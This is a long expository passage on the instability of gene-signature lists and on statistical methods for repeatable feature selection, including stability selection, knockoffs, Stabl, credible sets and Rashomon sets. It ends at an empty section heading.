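In breast cancer, the first signs of instability came from comparing published gene lists. One group had linked 456 genes to survival and van 't Veer's team had found 231, but only 17 genes were on both lists. The groups had used different arrays, patients and analyses, any of which could account for the disagreement. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ruled out these explanations by using only van 't Veer's dataset and method. They analyzed 96 patients and the 5,852 genes whose expression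 varied enough to be useful.

They first drew many groups of 77 patients from the 96, keeping the ratio of good to poor outcomes, and listed the 70 genes most correlated with survival in each. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared an average of only 33.7 genes. When they drew the groups of 77 by bootstrap, to imitate separate studies more closely, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

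Chance alone would give an overlap of 0.8 genes, so the two results correspond to stabilities of 0.48 and 0.16. Both results use the same patients, genes and ranking method, and the first stability is three times the second only because the researchers drew the resamples differently. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study describes the resampling.

They also asked whether the top 70 genes predicted better than those ranked below them. They ranked all the genes on van 't Veer's training patients, cut the ranking into consecutive blocks of 70, and built a classifier from each block. Seven other blocks predicted as well as the first, and the lowest of them held the genes ranked 701 to 770. (The paper counts seven but lists eight ranges of ranks.) They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70%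 of the divisions, at least one lower block matched or beat the top one, and on average about four did.

Some of these ties must be due to chance, since 5,852 genes make up to 83 blocks and a test set of 19 patients is too small to distinguish classifiers of similar quality. The broader finding does not depend on the ties. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes correlated with survival, at a threshold that allows about 10% of them to be false positives. Several genes outside the top 70 had known roles in cancer, such as *EZH2* (rank 92), *NRAS* (260) and *IL-6* (502). The researchers concluded that the top 70 should not be treated as the main candidates for new drugs.

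They name three causes of the instability:

- Many genes are correlated with survival.
- The differences between these correlations are small.
- The correlations fluctuate strongly from one group of patients to another.

The list is unstable only when all three conditions hold together. With 77 patients, the typical random error in a gene's correlation was estimated at about 0.1, while the correlations of the leading genes lay between 0.3 and 0.5. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.45 and another has 0.40, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the better gene ranks higher in only about 64% of studies. The top 70 stays the same only if every gene in it outranks all 5,782 others, which is about 405,000 comparisons.

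*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives a general bound that supports the same point. If two features have importance scores that vary independently from run to run, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a gap Δ between their averages, the probability that the weaker feature ranks at least as high is at most (σ₁² + σ₂²)/Δ². With a standard error of 0.1 for each gene, keeping this bound below 5% requires a gap of 0.63, which is larger than the correlation of any gene on the list. The bound is conservative because it holds for any error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, the required gap is about 0.23, which is still larger than the difference between correlations of 0.3 and 0.5.

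Ein-Dor and colleagues also suggest a biological reason for the third cause. Breast cancer may consist of several diseases, each with its own important genes. A gene's correlation would then rise and fall with the number of patients in the study who have the disease in which it is important. If so, a larger study of mixed patients would make the ranking stable but would not put these genes at the top, and researchers would do better to separate the subgroups first.

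### How many patients a repeatable list would take

The error in a correlation shrinks as a study grows, so a large enough study should give a repeatable list. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that two breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for their lists of predictive genes to overlap by 50%. Most studies at the time had between a few dozen and a few hundred patients.

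Their method, called probably approximately correct sorting, treats a study as a noisy attempt to rank genes by their true correlation with the outcome. The true correlations follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A study of n patients measures each correlation with a random error whose variance is 1/(n − 3), on a transformed scale that makes the errors normal. The errors have the same variance for every gene and are independent between genes. The model then gives the share of top genes that two studies of the same size would have in common.

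Only the spread of the true correlations has to be estimated from data. The variance of the error is known, so subtracting it from the observed variance gives the true variance. For one breast cancer dataset, the true variance was estimated at about 0.0045, so a typical gene's true correlation is only about 0.07 away from zero. The typical error with 77 patients is 0.12, so the ranking reflects error more than signal. With 2,000 patients, the error falls to 0.02 and the ranking starts to reflect the true order.

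Applied to 5,852 genes, the model implies that two independent studies of 77 patients each would share only about two of their top 70 genes, whereas the bootstrap gave 12.2. The bootstrap overestimates the overlap because it treats the 96 patients as the whole population. The correlations observed in those patients already contain error, which spreads them out and makes the leading genes appear further ahead of the rest than they are.

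The estimate of several thousand patients depends on the model's assumptions. In 2017, Royi Jacobovic objected that these conflict with other assumptions researchers often make about gene expression, such as sparsity (only a few genes matter). He also argued that the method used to check the model's assumptions can miss severe violations, so the model may overestimate the number of patients needed.

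In the extreme case where exactly 70 genes have a true correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and the other 5,782 have none, two studies of 300 patients each would produce almost identical lists. The typical error in a measured correlation would be about 0.06, so the highest measured correlation among the irrelevant genes would be roughly 0.2. In the breast cancer data, over a thousand genes are weakly correlated with survival, so the objection is probably weaker there than for a disease in which a few genes dominate.

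Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the prediction on real tumours by pooling eight breast cancer datasets, all from the same type of array, into a set of 1,372 samples. He drew random groups of patients from the pool and selected the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. Two lists overlapped by 1.33% on average when each group had 100 patients, and by 16.56% when each had 600.

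Kim regards this as good agreement with the 2006 model, in which a 20% overlap in selected features required roughly 500 to 800 patients. The overlap between separate studies would probably be lower, because two random groups of 600 from a pool of 1,372 share about 262 patients, and every group contains a similar mixture of the eight original studies.

Predictions became consistent with far fewer patients than gene lists did. Kim built classifiers from different groups of patients and applied them to the same 100 held-out patients. Two classifiers gave the same prediction for 83% of these patients when trained on groups of 100, for 91% with groups of 200 and for 95% with groups of 300. He concludes that the right sample size depends on the aim, since a few hundred patients may be enough for consistent predictions but thousands may be necessary for a consistent gene list.

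Consistent predictions can still be wrong. Even the best classifiers, trained on 500 patients, misclassified 35% of the held-out patients on average. The agreement figures also lack the correction for chance that Nogueira and colleagues require when comparing feature lists. If every classifier put 70% of patients in the good-prognosis group, two unrelated classifiers would agree on 58% of all patients by chance.

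### Whether a better selection method helps

Since few studies can recruit thousands of patients, researchers have looked for selection methods that give more stable lists from the data they have. Haury and colleagues compared eight methods, including simple filters, recursive feature elimination and the lasso, on four breast cancer datasets. They ran each method on its own and in three versions that combine results from many resamples, for a total of 32 variants. The more elaborate methods generally did no better than simple filters, and combining results from resamples did not generally help. Ranking genes by the t-statistic gave the best overall results for accuracy, stability and biological interpretation.

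The filter's stability may come partly from redundancy. The filter tends to keep both of two similar genes, whereas the lasso tends to keep only one, and replacing a few patients can change which one.

More recently, Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024) used seven gene datasets to compare four classifiers that select features during training. They propose judging a classifier by its stability and accuracy together.

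Lists drawn from newer kinds of data are often unstable too. *Optimizing Prognostic Biomarker Discovery in Pancreatic Cancer Through Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection* (Zobolas, George and colleagues, 2025) covers three groups of 125, 81 and 71 patients with pancreatic cancer. Each patient's data included several kinds of measurement, such as gene expression, mutations, protein levels and features of tissue images, for a total of 1,319 to 10,007 features. The researchers randomly split each group 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and selected features separately in each training set.

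The researchers measured stability with Nogueira's formula, and the values were mostly below 0.4. Two training sets drawn this way share about 80% of their patients, so separate studies would probably agree less on which features to select. Stability was highest in the smallest group of patients, which also had by far the fewest features. They attribute this to the small number of features and the many zeros in the data, which leave a method fewer candidates to choose from.

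A version of the lasso for survival data gave the least stable lists. It selected 200 to 300 features in the two larger groups of patients, while methods that combined the votes of many models usually selected about 50. The method that combined nine types of model was the most stable on the protein levels of the largest group, although the differences between the voting methods were generally small.

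Greater stability did little to improve prediction. The researchers measured prediction with the C-index, the counterpart of the AUROC for survival times, where 0.5 is again chance. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across the three patient groups and varied little with the selection method. No method beat a model that used only clinical variables such as age, sex and tumour stage. Adding only gene expression to the clinical variables worked better than adding every kind of measurement, with a C-index of about 0.64 in the two larger groups. So the data contain some molecular signal, but the selected lists are not very repeatable and, taken together, are not much use for prediction.

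### Random seeds, resamples and new cohorts

A list can change between runs for several reasons, and studies often report a single stability figure without saying which reason it covers. Many algorithms make random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. A random forest, for example, builds each of its decision trees from a random sample of the patients. Running such an algorithm twice on the same data with different seeds can give two different lists. A t-test filter makes no random choices, so it always returns the same 70 genes from the same 78 patients, even if other patients would give a very different list.

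Researchers can nearly eliminate variation from random seeds by averaging over many runs, which only takes more computing time. Averaging does not reduce the variation that comes from having a limited number of patients. If a study reports the same genes from 100 seeds, its list barely depends on the seed, but it may still change as much with a different sample of patients as the 70-gene list did.

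Resampling the patients shows how much the selected features depend on who happened to take part. But every resample comes from the same hospital, laboratory and recruitment process. A new cohort changes these as well, so we should expect lists from different cohorts to agree less than lists from resamples. Haury and colleagues therefore measured stability on samples with 80% of their patients in common, on samples from one dataset with no patients in common, and on different datasets. Agreement was much lower in the second and third settings than in the first.

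Varga, Martinez-Archundia and colleagues (2026), in *A systems microbiology framework for reproducible multi-dataset omics integration*, selected seven genes using blood cells from 15 long COVID patients and 18 healthy controls. Their method combines rankings from eight classifiers and removes the weakest genes step by step. They report that it was more stable over 50 resampled runs than the methods they compared it with.

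All of these runs drew on the same 33 people. If the 15 patients happened to be older than the controls, most resamples would contain the same difference, and a gene whose activity changes with age could be selected repeatedly. The runs could also select from only 785 genes, which the makers of the test had picked for their connection with exhausted immune cells, so a list of immune genes from this test is less informative than the same list from an array covering the whole genome.

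Varga and colleagues then tested the same seven genes on four other datasets, including one of whole blood and one of lung and colon tissue from people who had died of COVID-19. They trained a new classifier on these genes to see whether it could tell the groups apart. This is a useful test of whether the genes carry information elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the method would have selected them again if it had started from one of the other datasets. The results on equivalent signatures suggest that many other gene sets might have passed the same test.

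### What the glioma study repeated

A stability estimate also depends on how much of the selection the researchers rerun. Choosing a signature usually takes several steps, such as discarding genes that vary little, ranking the rest, searching for a good combination and deciding on its size. Each step can give a different result when the patients change. If a study repeats only one step on resampled patients, it measures the stability of that step and not of the whole selection.

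Akgüller and colleagues tested how consistently the genes in their ten-gene glioma panel ranked highly across 100 bootstrap resamples of the 187 training tumours. In each resample, they ranked the 5,000 most variable genes by an F-statistic, which measures how well a single gene separates the two types of tumour. On average, a panel gene ranked in the top 50 in 80% of resamples, in the top 100 in 93% and in the top 200 in 99%.

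As described, the bootstrap repeats only a filter ranking. It omits the network of co-expressed genes and the search for a minimal combination, which the paper presents as its innovation. It also omits the cross-validation that set the panel size at ten. How serious these omissions are depends on which of the paper's two accounts of the panel is right. If the ten genes came from the network search, the bootstrap tested a different procedure. If they were the top ten in the ranking, it tested the right ranking with a more lenient cut-off.

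The cut-off matters because the panel contains ten genes, and a gene can stay in the top 50 while dropping out of the top ten. *HK2*, one of the two drug targets the researchers propose, was in the top 50 in only about 60% of resamples. A direct test would select ten genes in every resample and compare the lists. A separate repeat of the selection, which the researchers call "patient-safe", comes closer to this test and recovered eight of the ten genes.

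The paper also compares the panel with the 1,009 other genes that reached the top 200 at least once. Panel genes reached the top 200 in a median of 99.5% of resamples, compared with 7% for the others, a highly significant difference. But if, as the simpler account holds, the panel consists of the ten genes that ranked highest in these same 187 tumours, resamples of the tumours are bound to favour them. The comparison would then have come out much the same for the top ten genes of any dataset, including one of pure noise.

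None of this makes the panel unstable, and the filter ranking looks fairly repeatable for most of the ten genes, which fits the large differences in gene activity between glioblastoma and slower-growing gliomas. The evidence supports a claim that the ranking is repeatable, but the paper goes further and describes the whole signature as "a reproducible biological selection".

### Different names for one process

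Although a change in the selected genes has so far counted as a failure, the finding may still be stable if the genes stand for the same process. Suppose 50 of 5,000 genes are equally good but noisy measures of how fast a tumour's cells divide, and a selection method picks five of the 50 at random on each run. Two lists then share half a gene on average, and the stability is 0.10, which is poor on the usual scale, even though every run selected only genes that reflect cell division.

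Sechidis and colleagues (2019) argue that the usual measures underestimate stability in such cases. Their alternative accounts for how the selections of similar features vary together. If one gene tends to come in when a similar gene drops out, the two changes cancel. Because every run selects five genes from the group, treating all 50 as fully interchangeable raises the stability from 0.10 to 1.

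Several other measures make a similar adjustment, and the choice between them affects the result. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares six of them on all 16,384 possible pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features. The stability values from all six differed greatly from those of the unadjusted measure, and some of the six also differed from one another. One often gave higher values than the others to pairs that already scored well. According to the paper, this is a problem when software tunes a model for stability, because the software searches for those high values.

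The adjustment depends on which features are judged interchangeable. Correlated features may not be, as X1 and X2 showed in the suppressor example. If a measure treated those two as equivalent, a selection that kept X1 in one run and X2 in the next would count as stable, even though only X1 predicts anything by itself.

Claims about shared processes need a correction for chance, just as claims about shared genes do. Suppose a process such as cell division involves 2% of all genes. A random list of 70 genes has a 76% chance of including at least one gene from the process, and two such lists have a 57% chance of each including at least one. If the process involves 20% of genes, two such lists will almost always each include at least one.

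A stronger test would be to fix the groups of genes in advance, repeat the selection on many resamples, and check whether the same groups come up more often than in random lists of the same length. Kim's finding that classifiers with few genes in common make similar predictions is consistent with a shared process but does not identify it.

### An artefact that is selected every time

A list of selected features can also be stable but wrong. A rule that always selects the first ten genes in alphabetical order has a stability of 1. A flaw in how a study collected its samples can similarly make a sensible method select the same wrong genes repeatedly.

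Suppose a laboratory kept its patients' blood in a freezer for ten years and collected its controls' blood last month. Five proteins break down slowly in storage, so their levels are much lower in the patients' samples, and a filter set to select five proteins picks these five in every resample. The stability is 1 and the classifier is highly accurate, although the proteins have nothing to do with the disease. In the cell-division example, the method found a real process but had a stability of 0.10.

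Adding patients does not help if the laboratory treats their samples the same way. The difference in storage remains while the random error shrinks, so the five proteins stand out more clearly. Methods that keep only the features selected in a large share of resamples, such as stability selection, would also keep all five, because the storage difference is present in the resamples too. A second hospital could expose the mistake if it stored the blood of patients and controls equally long. If it also used old samples for patients and fresh ones for controls, it would probably select the same five proteins.

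## Methods that aim for repeatable selections with few false ones

Resampling can help select features as well as measure how much a list of them varies. A researcher runs a selection method on many resamples of the data and keeps only the features it selects often. Haury and colleagues found that combining resamples did not generally improve gene lists. The usual reason to do it is instead that, under certain assumptions, it limits the expected number of false selections, which an ordinary lasso does not.

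### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced a procedure that works with any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the patients, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Calculate each feature's selection frequency, the share of half-samples in which the method selected it.
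5. Keep the features whose frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If the method has a setting such as the lasso's λ, they try a range of values and use each feature's highest frequency.

Let p be the number of measured features, q the average number that the method selects from a half-sample, and V the number of false selections on the final list. Their bound on the expected value of V is

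E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 10,000 features and q = 50, q²/p is 0.25. For a threshold of 0.9, we divide this by 0.8, so the expected number of false selections is at most 0.31. For a threshold of 0.6, we divide by 0.2, and the limit rises to 1.25.

The bound follows from comparing halves that have no patients in common. On average, an irrelevant feature has at most a q/p = 0.5% chance of being selected in any one half. Two separate halves give independent results, so its chance of being selected in both is at most 0.005², or 0.000025. If a feature has a frequency of 0.9, the method missed it in 10% of the halves. Even if every miss fell in a different pair of halves, only 20% of the pairs would contain a miss, so the method selected the feature in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. For an irrelevant feature, this share of pairs averages at most 0.000025. Because the share is never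 negative, its probability of reaching 0.8 is at most 0.000025/0.8, or about 0.00003. Multiplying by 10,000 features gives the bound of 0.31.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated stability selection on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most correlated with production, then shuffled the values of all the other genes across the samples, so that any link between a shuffled gene and the outcome was due to chance. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

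A false selection here means a selected feature whose coefficient in the true model is zero, meaning it adds nothing once we know the other features. The bound requires the original method to do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also requires the irrelevant features to be exchangeable, so that none has a better chance of selection than another.

Gene data can easily violate this second assumption. Suppose a disease depends on the sum of two independent genes with equal variance, and a third gene tracks that sum with some noise. If the noise has a quarter of the sum's variance, the third gene has a correlation of 0.89 with the sum, compared with 0.71 for each of the first two. The lasso will then select the third gene in nearly every half-sample, even though its true coefficient is zero, so the list will almost always contain a false selection, regardless of the bound.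 Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is not guaranteed in real data, but report that the bound held up well in their numerical tests.

They also offer a partial remedy, the randomised lasso, which varies each feature's penalty at random in each run. A misleading feature then sometimes gets a heavier penalty than the genes it stands in for, so it is selected less often. In the bacterial data, this version ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. A newer method, *2D Stability Selection* (2026), is meant to address the same problem by adding random noise of different strengths to the measurements and averaging the selection frequencies.

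### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. Their method splits the patients at random into two halves, runs the selection on each half, and repeats this for 50 splits by default. Their bound holds for any number of these pairs of halves, even one. The original bound strictly covers only the average over all possible half-samples, which nobody can compute for a study of ordinary size.

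In exchange, they redefine an error as the selection of a feature with a low selection probability, meaning one that the original method would select from a random half-sample with a probability of at most θ. They suggest setting θ to q/p, the average selection probability over all features. The expected number of such features on the final list is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number that the method selects from a single half. With 1,000 features, q = 50 and a threshold of π = 0.6, this factor is 0.05/0.2, so the final list contains on average at most a quarter as many of these features as a selection from a single half.

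Shah and Samworth argue that a precise definition of signal and noise does not help here, because the procedure can only favour the features that the original method favours. The new bound is therefore more dependable than the old one but supports a weaker conclusion. The gene that tracks the sum of two others has a high selection probability, so selecting it no longer counts as an error under this definition.

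They also tightened the bound by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of selection frequencies, which their simulations supported. The tighter bound made a large difference in a dataset of 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples, with 1,908 genes. Calling every sample a tumour misclassifies 33% of the test samples. With q = 8 and an allowance of 0.5 low-probability genes, the procedure kept 1.1 genes on average under the original bound, and the error was 22%. Under the tighter bound it kept 5.1 genes and the error was 16%, which shows that too much caution about false selections can reduce accuracy considerably.

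### Correlated features and cluster stability selection

Correlation can also make stability selection miss important genes. If gene B is an exact copy of gene A, the lasso may select A in 50% of the half-samples and B in the rest. Each gene then has a selection frequency of about 0.5, so both fall below a threshold of 0.6, even if they carry the strongest signal in the data.

Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a version of this result in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In their example, two features are slightly noisy measurements of the same hidden variable, and a third has a weaker effect of its own. As the sample grows, the selection frequency of each noisy measurement approaches 0.5 while that of the weaker feature approaches 1, even though either measurement would predict better than the weaker feature.

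They also simulated 200 observations of 100 features, of which ten were noisy measurements of one hidden variable with a strong effect, ten had weaker effects and 80 were irrelevant. Stability selection gave the ten noisy measurements lower selection frequencies than many of the weaker features. For most list lengths, its selections predicted worse than those of the lasso alone.

Their remedy first groups correlated features, using existing knowledge or clustering. It then counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group, so the pair of copied genes would have a frequency of 1. A weighted average of the members represents the group in the model. The weights can be equal or can be larger for members the lasso selected more often. If ten measurements each have a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable and their errors are independent, their plain average has a correlation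 of 0.99 with it.

The complementary-pairs bound also applies to groups of features. An error is then the selection of a group from which the lasso rarely selects anything, so the bound offers little protection against badly formed groups. For example, if a group contains 200 irrelevant genes and the lasso selects each independently in 0.5% of half-samples, it will select at least one in 63% of half-samples, and the group will pass a threshold of 0.6.

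### Knockoffs as negative controls

Laboratories run negative controls, samples that lack the substance being tested for, to see how often a test gives a false positive. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to features. For each real feature, the method creates a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. The knockoffs reproduce the correlations among the real features but add no information about the outcome. The method selects a feature only if it appears considerably more important than its knockoff.

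With the lasso, a researcher can fit one model to the real features and the knockoffs together, then subtract the absolute weight of each knockoff from that of its original. Call the difference W. For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. The researcher chooses the smallest cut-off t for which

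(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t)

does not exceed a target such as 10%, and selects the features with W of at least t. If 40 features have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets the target.

This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections on the list. Stability selection instead limits the expected number of false selections, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) calls the per-family error rate. The difference matters for small panels such as a five-gene test, which knockoffs cannot produce at a 10% target. Because the numerator is at least 1, they return either ten or more features or none. The 10% is an average over repeated studies, so the share of false selections on any single list may be lower or higher.

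Shuffling each gene's values would be an easier way to make controls, but it destroys the correlations between genes. An irrelevant gene that is correlated with a relevant one is more likely to enter the model than its shuffled version, so comparing against shuffled genes would underestimate the number of false selections.

Candès and colleagues count a selection as false if the feature lies outside the Markov boundary. A knockoff of gene A must have the same correlation with gene B as A does, so if B is an exact copy of A, the knockoff must be identical to both. Neither gene can then score higher than its knockoff, and the procedure selects neither. This is not an error under their definition, because each gene is redundant given the other, but the reader learns nothing about the signal the two genes share.

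Knockoffs need no assumption about how the outcome depends on the features, but the researcher must know the features' joint distribution, meaning how they vary together. Candès and colleagues argue that this is often the easier requirement, especially in genetics, where many studies have measured the same variants in people with different diseases. They present preliminary evidence that knockoffs also work when this distribution is estimated. In a breast cancer study with 25,000 genes, though, researchers would have to estimate more than 300 million pairwise correlations from 78 patients.

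On data from a British study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. This suggests that the method is more sensitive, provided that the false discovery rate was under control.

### Stabl

Stability selection requires the researcher to choose a threshold, and knockoffs require a target error rate. Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, combine the two methods so that the data determine the threshold. Their algorithm, Stabl, works as follows:

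1. Create an artificial feature for each real one, either as a knockoff or by shuffling.
2. Fit a regression that selects features, such as the lasso, to many random half-samples of the combined data, using a range of penalties.
3. Record each feature's highest selection frequency.
4. For every possible threshold, add 1 to the number of artificial features that reach it and divide by the number of real features that do.
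5. Choose the threshold with the lowest ratio, keep the real features that reach it, and fit the final model to them.

Suppose 50 real and nine artificial features reach a frequency of 0.3, so the ratio is (9 + 1)/50, or 0.20. At 0.5, the numbers fall to 25 and one, and the ratio is 0.08. At 0.8, only six real features and no artificial ones remain, and the ratio rises to 0.17. Stabl uses the threshold with the lowest ratio, which of these three is 0.5. In a dataset with little signal, even the lowest ratio may be high.

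Assuming that the artificial features and the irrelevant real ones are exchangeable, Hédou and colleagues prove that the true share of false selections has a probability of at most 1/c of being at least c times the minimised ratio. In the example, the true share could therefore be 0.16 or more up to half of the time. They also prove a sharper result for cases with many false selections, but it helps little with a list of ten features.

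Results were more encouraging on synthetic datasets, where the informative features were known, for example 25 out of 1,000, with between 50 and 1,000 samples. Stabl selected fewer features than the lasso, with a smaller share of false ones and about the same predictive accuracy. The ratio that Stabl minimises was consistently higher than the true false discovery rate, which makes it a conservative estimate. When features were highly correlated, Stabl's selections overlapped with the true set no more than those of the elastic net, a regression that combines the lasso and ridge penalties, but Stabl still had a smaller share of false selections.

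The tests also suggest that no single threshold suits every study. In stability selection, a threshold of 30% worked best with fewer than 75 samples, and 80% worked best with more than 500. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had reported that the threshold makes little difference, but only for values between 60% and 90%. The original error bound applies only to thresholds above 50%, so a researcher who uses a lower one for a small study loses that error control.

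Hédou and colleagues then applied Stabl to five clinical studies, on pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), the severity of COVID-19, the time until labour, preterm birth, and infection after surgery. It selected between 4 and 34 features per study, from roughly 1,400 to 35,000, and predicted about as well as the regressions it was built on. The pre-eclampsia study had 49 women and 37,184 measurements of RNA in blood plasma. Stabl with the lasso kept nine of these measurements, less than a twentieth of what the lasso alone selected. In the COVID-19 study, stability selection with a threshold of 30% gave an AUROC of 0.85, while a threshold of 50% selected no proteins.

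For the new surgery study, Hédou and colleagues chose 93 of 274 patients so that those who developed an infection and those who did not were similar in age, sex and other clinical characteristics. Stabl selected 25 features of immune cells and blood proteins measured before the operation, and the model's AUROC was 0.82. Matching the patients makes some alternative explanations less likely, which no selection algorithm can do by itself.

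Because nobody knows which features are truly informative in these five studies, the researchers could compare list lengths and predictions but could not count false selections. Their claim that Stabl's biomarkers are more reliable depends on the synthetic tests and on the artificial features behaving like the irrelevant real ones. They also note that Stabl can be too conservative and may leave out informative features that are unnecessary for prediction.

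### Credible sets in genetics

Neighbouring DNA variants are often inherited together, so dozens of them may be near copies of one another. A study can therefore show that a stretch of DNA is associated with a disease without identifying which variant is responsible. Geneticists often report a credible set instead, which is a group of variants that probably contains the responsible one.

SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", is a widely used method for this. It models the outcome as the sum of a few effects, each coming from exactly one variant, and calculates the probability that each variant is the source of a given effect. A 95% credible set is the smallest group of variants whose probabilities for that effect add up to at least 95%. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.38, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.03, the first three add up to 0.93, so the set also includes the fourth. Two variants that are exact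 copies of each other would get 0.5 each, and the set would contain both.

Cluster stability selection also reports groups, but it needs the groups in advance and treats their members as measurements of the same thing. A credible set comes from the analysis itself, and means that one of its variants probably has the effect but the data are not enough to identify which. For copied genes, reporting such a set is more honest than choosing one gene arbitrarily.

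A credible set is false if none of its variants has an effect in the model. The 95% depends on the model being right, including its assumption that the responsible variant is among those measured. If the laboratory did not measure that variant, the set may contain only its neighbours.

### Looking at every good model

Another approach is to examine all the models that predict well, instead of choosing one and interpreting its features. For a class of models, such as all small decision trees, the Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

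error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

where ε is a small margin that the researcher sets. The name comes from a Japanese film that gives four different views of the same murder.

Models that predict about equally well can disagree sharply about which features matter. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several models for predicting loan default. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.801, and a two-layer additive model had 0.806. Shuffling the values of one measure of revolving debt raised the logistic regression's error by 23% but did not change the additive model's, so someone who looked only at the logistic regression would have called the measure essential.

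The Rashomon set is itself unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a dataset of 124 observations and found sets ranging from ten models to more than ten thousand. Some good models in one resample did not use a feature that every good model in another resample relied on.

Their method therefore draws many bootstrap resamples, finds all the good models for each (the Rashomon set), and measures how much each model relies on a given feature, for instance by shuffling the feature's values and seeing how much the error rises. This gives a distribution of importance values for each resample. The method averages these distributions, so each resample counts equally, however many models it produced. Suppose a gene matters in eight of ten good models from one resample and in 4,000 of 10,000 from another. Averaging the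 two shares gives 60%, whereas pooling all the models would give about 40%.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes. The method and four of its competitors separated the variables that influenced the outcome from those that did not. Its advantage was clearer in estimating how important each variable was. Its intervals contained the values calculated on new datasets 95% of the time, while every competing method failed almost completely for at least one variable. These simulations had only six to ten variables each, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs on data with thousands.

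For a real application, they looked for genes and DNA-packaging patterns that distinguish cells with high and low levels of HIV RNA. They began with 74,031 infected cells, took a balanced sample of 14,614, and kept the 100 variables that individually best separated the two groups. The most important was *LINC00486*, a gene that no earlier work had linked to HIV. Its importance was above zero in 78.4% of the good decision trees, on average over the resamples. The method also gave high ranks to three genes with known links to HIV, which lends the result some support.

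The 78.4% describes decision trees and is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. Donnelly and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence that *LINC00486* is necessary for good models, but in 96.2% of the resamples, at least one good tree gained nothing from the gene. "Useful in most good trees" would be a fairer description. The cells came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show how much other people differ. The initial filter scored variables one at a time, so it could have removed genes that matter only in combination.

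### A newer method that promises less

Some recent methods use resampling to improve a ranking but give no error bound. *ARISE* (Khan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines seven filter scores and recalculates them on subsamples with equal numbers of patients from each class. It then builds a list one feature at a time, penalising features that resemble those already chosen and rewarding those that separate classes the list does not yet distinguish well. It uses cross-validation within the training data to weight these considerations.

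ARISE had the highest average performance on all five molecular datasets tested, each with 40 to 248 samples. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each class, was 0.793, compared with 0.771 for the best single filter. It led by 0.023 and 0.028 on two other measures. These gains are small but consistent. All the competing methods were filters, so the results do not show whether ARISE would beat the lasso or stability selection.

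The selected lists varied more than the accuracy did. With 35 features per list, the average Jaccard index between lists from different training sets was 0.836 in a dataset with 45 features and 0.237 in one with 22,283. Corrected for the overlap expected by chance, stability is roughly 0.60 for the 45-feature dataset and 0.38 for the larger one.

Khan and colleagues present the low overlap partly as a strength, because it suggests that the method can find alternative sets of features that predict equally well. The low overlap is also a reason not to attach much importance to the particular genes on any one list. They say that accurate prediction and reproducible biomarkers are separate goals, and they do not claim that the method controls false selections or that the selected features are causes.

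### What the error control is worth

Error control does not protect against artefacts such as the five proteins that broke down in the patients' stored blood. Those proteins would easily score higher than their knockoffs, because a knockoff carries no extra information about who was a patient, and every good model might rely on them. Selecting them would not count as an error under any of the guarantees, because they do help to predict who is ill in that dataset.

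In knockoffs and in stability selection with the original bound, a false feature is one that is statistically independent of the outcome given the other features. The complementary-pairs bound instead defines it as a feature with a low selection probability. Neither definition separates a protein that causes a disease from one whose level the disease raises. An exception is when researchers set the features themselves, as in the gene knockout experiments that Candès and colleagues mention, where the experimenter controls which genes are switched off. If the experimenter assigns the knockouts at random, a link with the outcome points to an effect of the gene.

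Even if these objections are right, there is a good case for these methods, because most studies use a selected list to decide what to investigate next. Donnelly and colleagues note that experiments on a gene's function take a long time and cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor. Suppose a laboratory plans to test 40 genes at $30,000 each. If 60% of them are on the list by chance, it will spend $720,000 on genes with no real association. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the expected waste is $120,000. Some of the remaining 36 genes will be artefacts or consequences of the disease, but the laboratory can afford the experiments needed to identify them.

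## Whether the chosen features beat random ones

Researchers usually defend a signature by showing that it predicts better than chance. The chance baseline can be a model trained on meaningless outcomes or a model trained on random genes. A signature can easily outperform the model trained on meaningless outcomes without outperforming the one trained on random genes, and only the comparison with random genes shows whether the selected genes predict better than others would.

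### Shuffled outcomes and random panels

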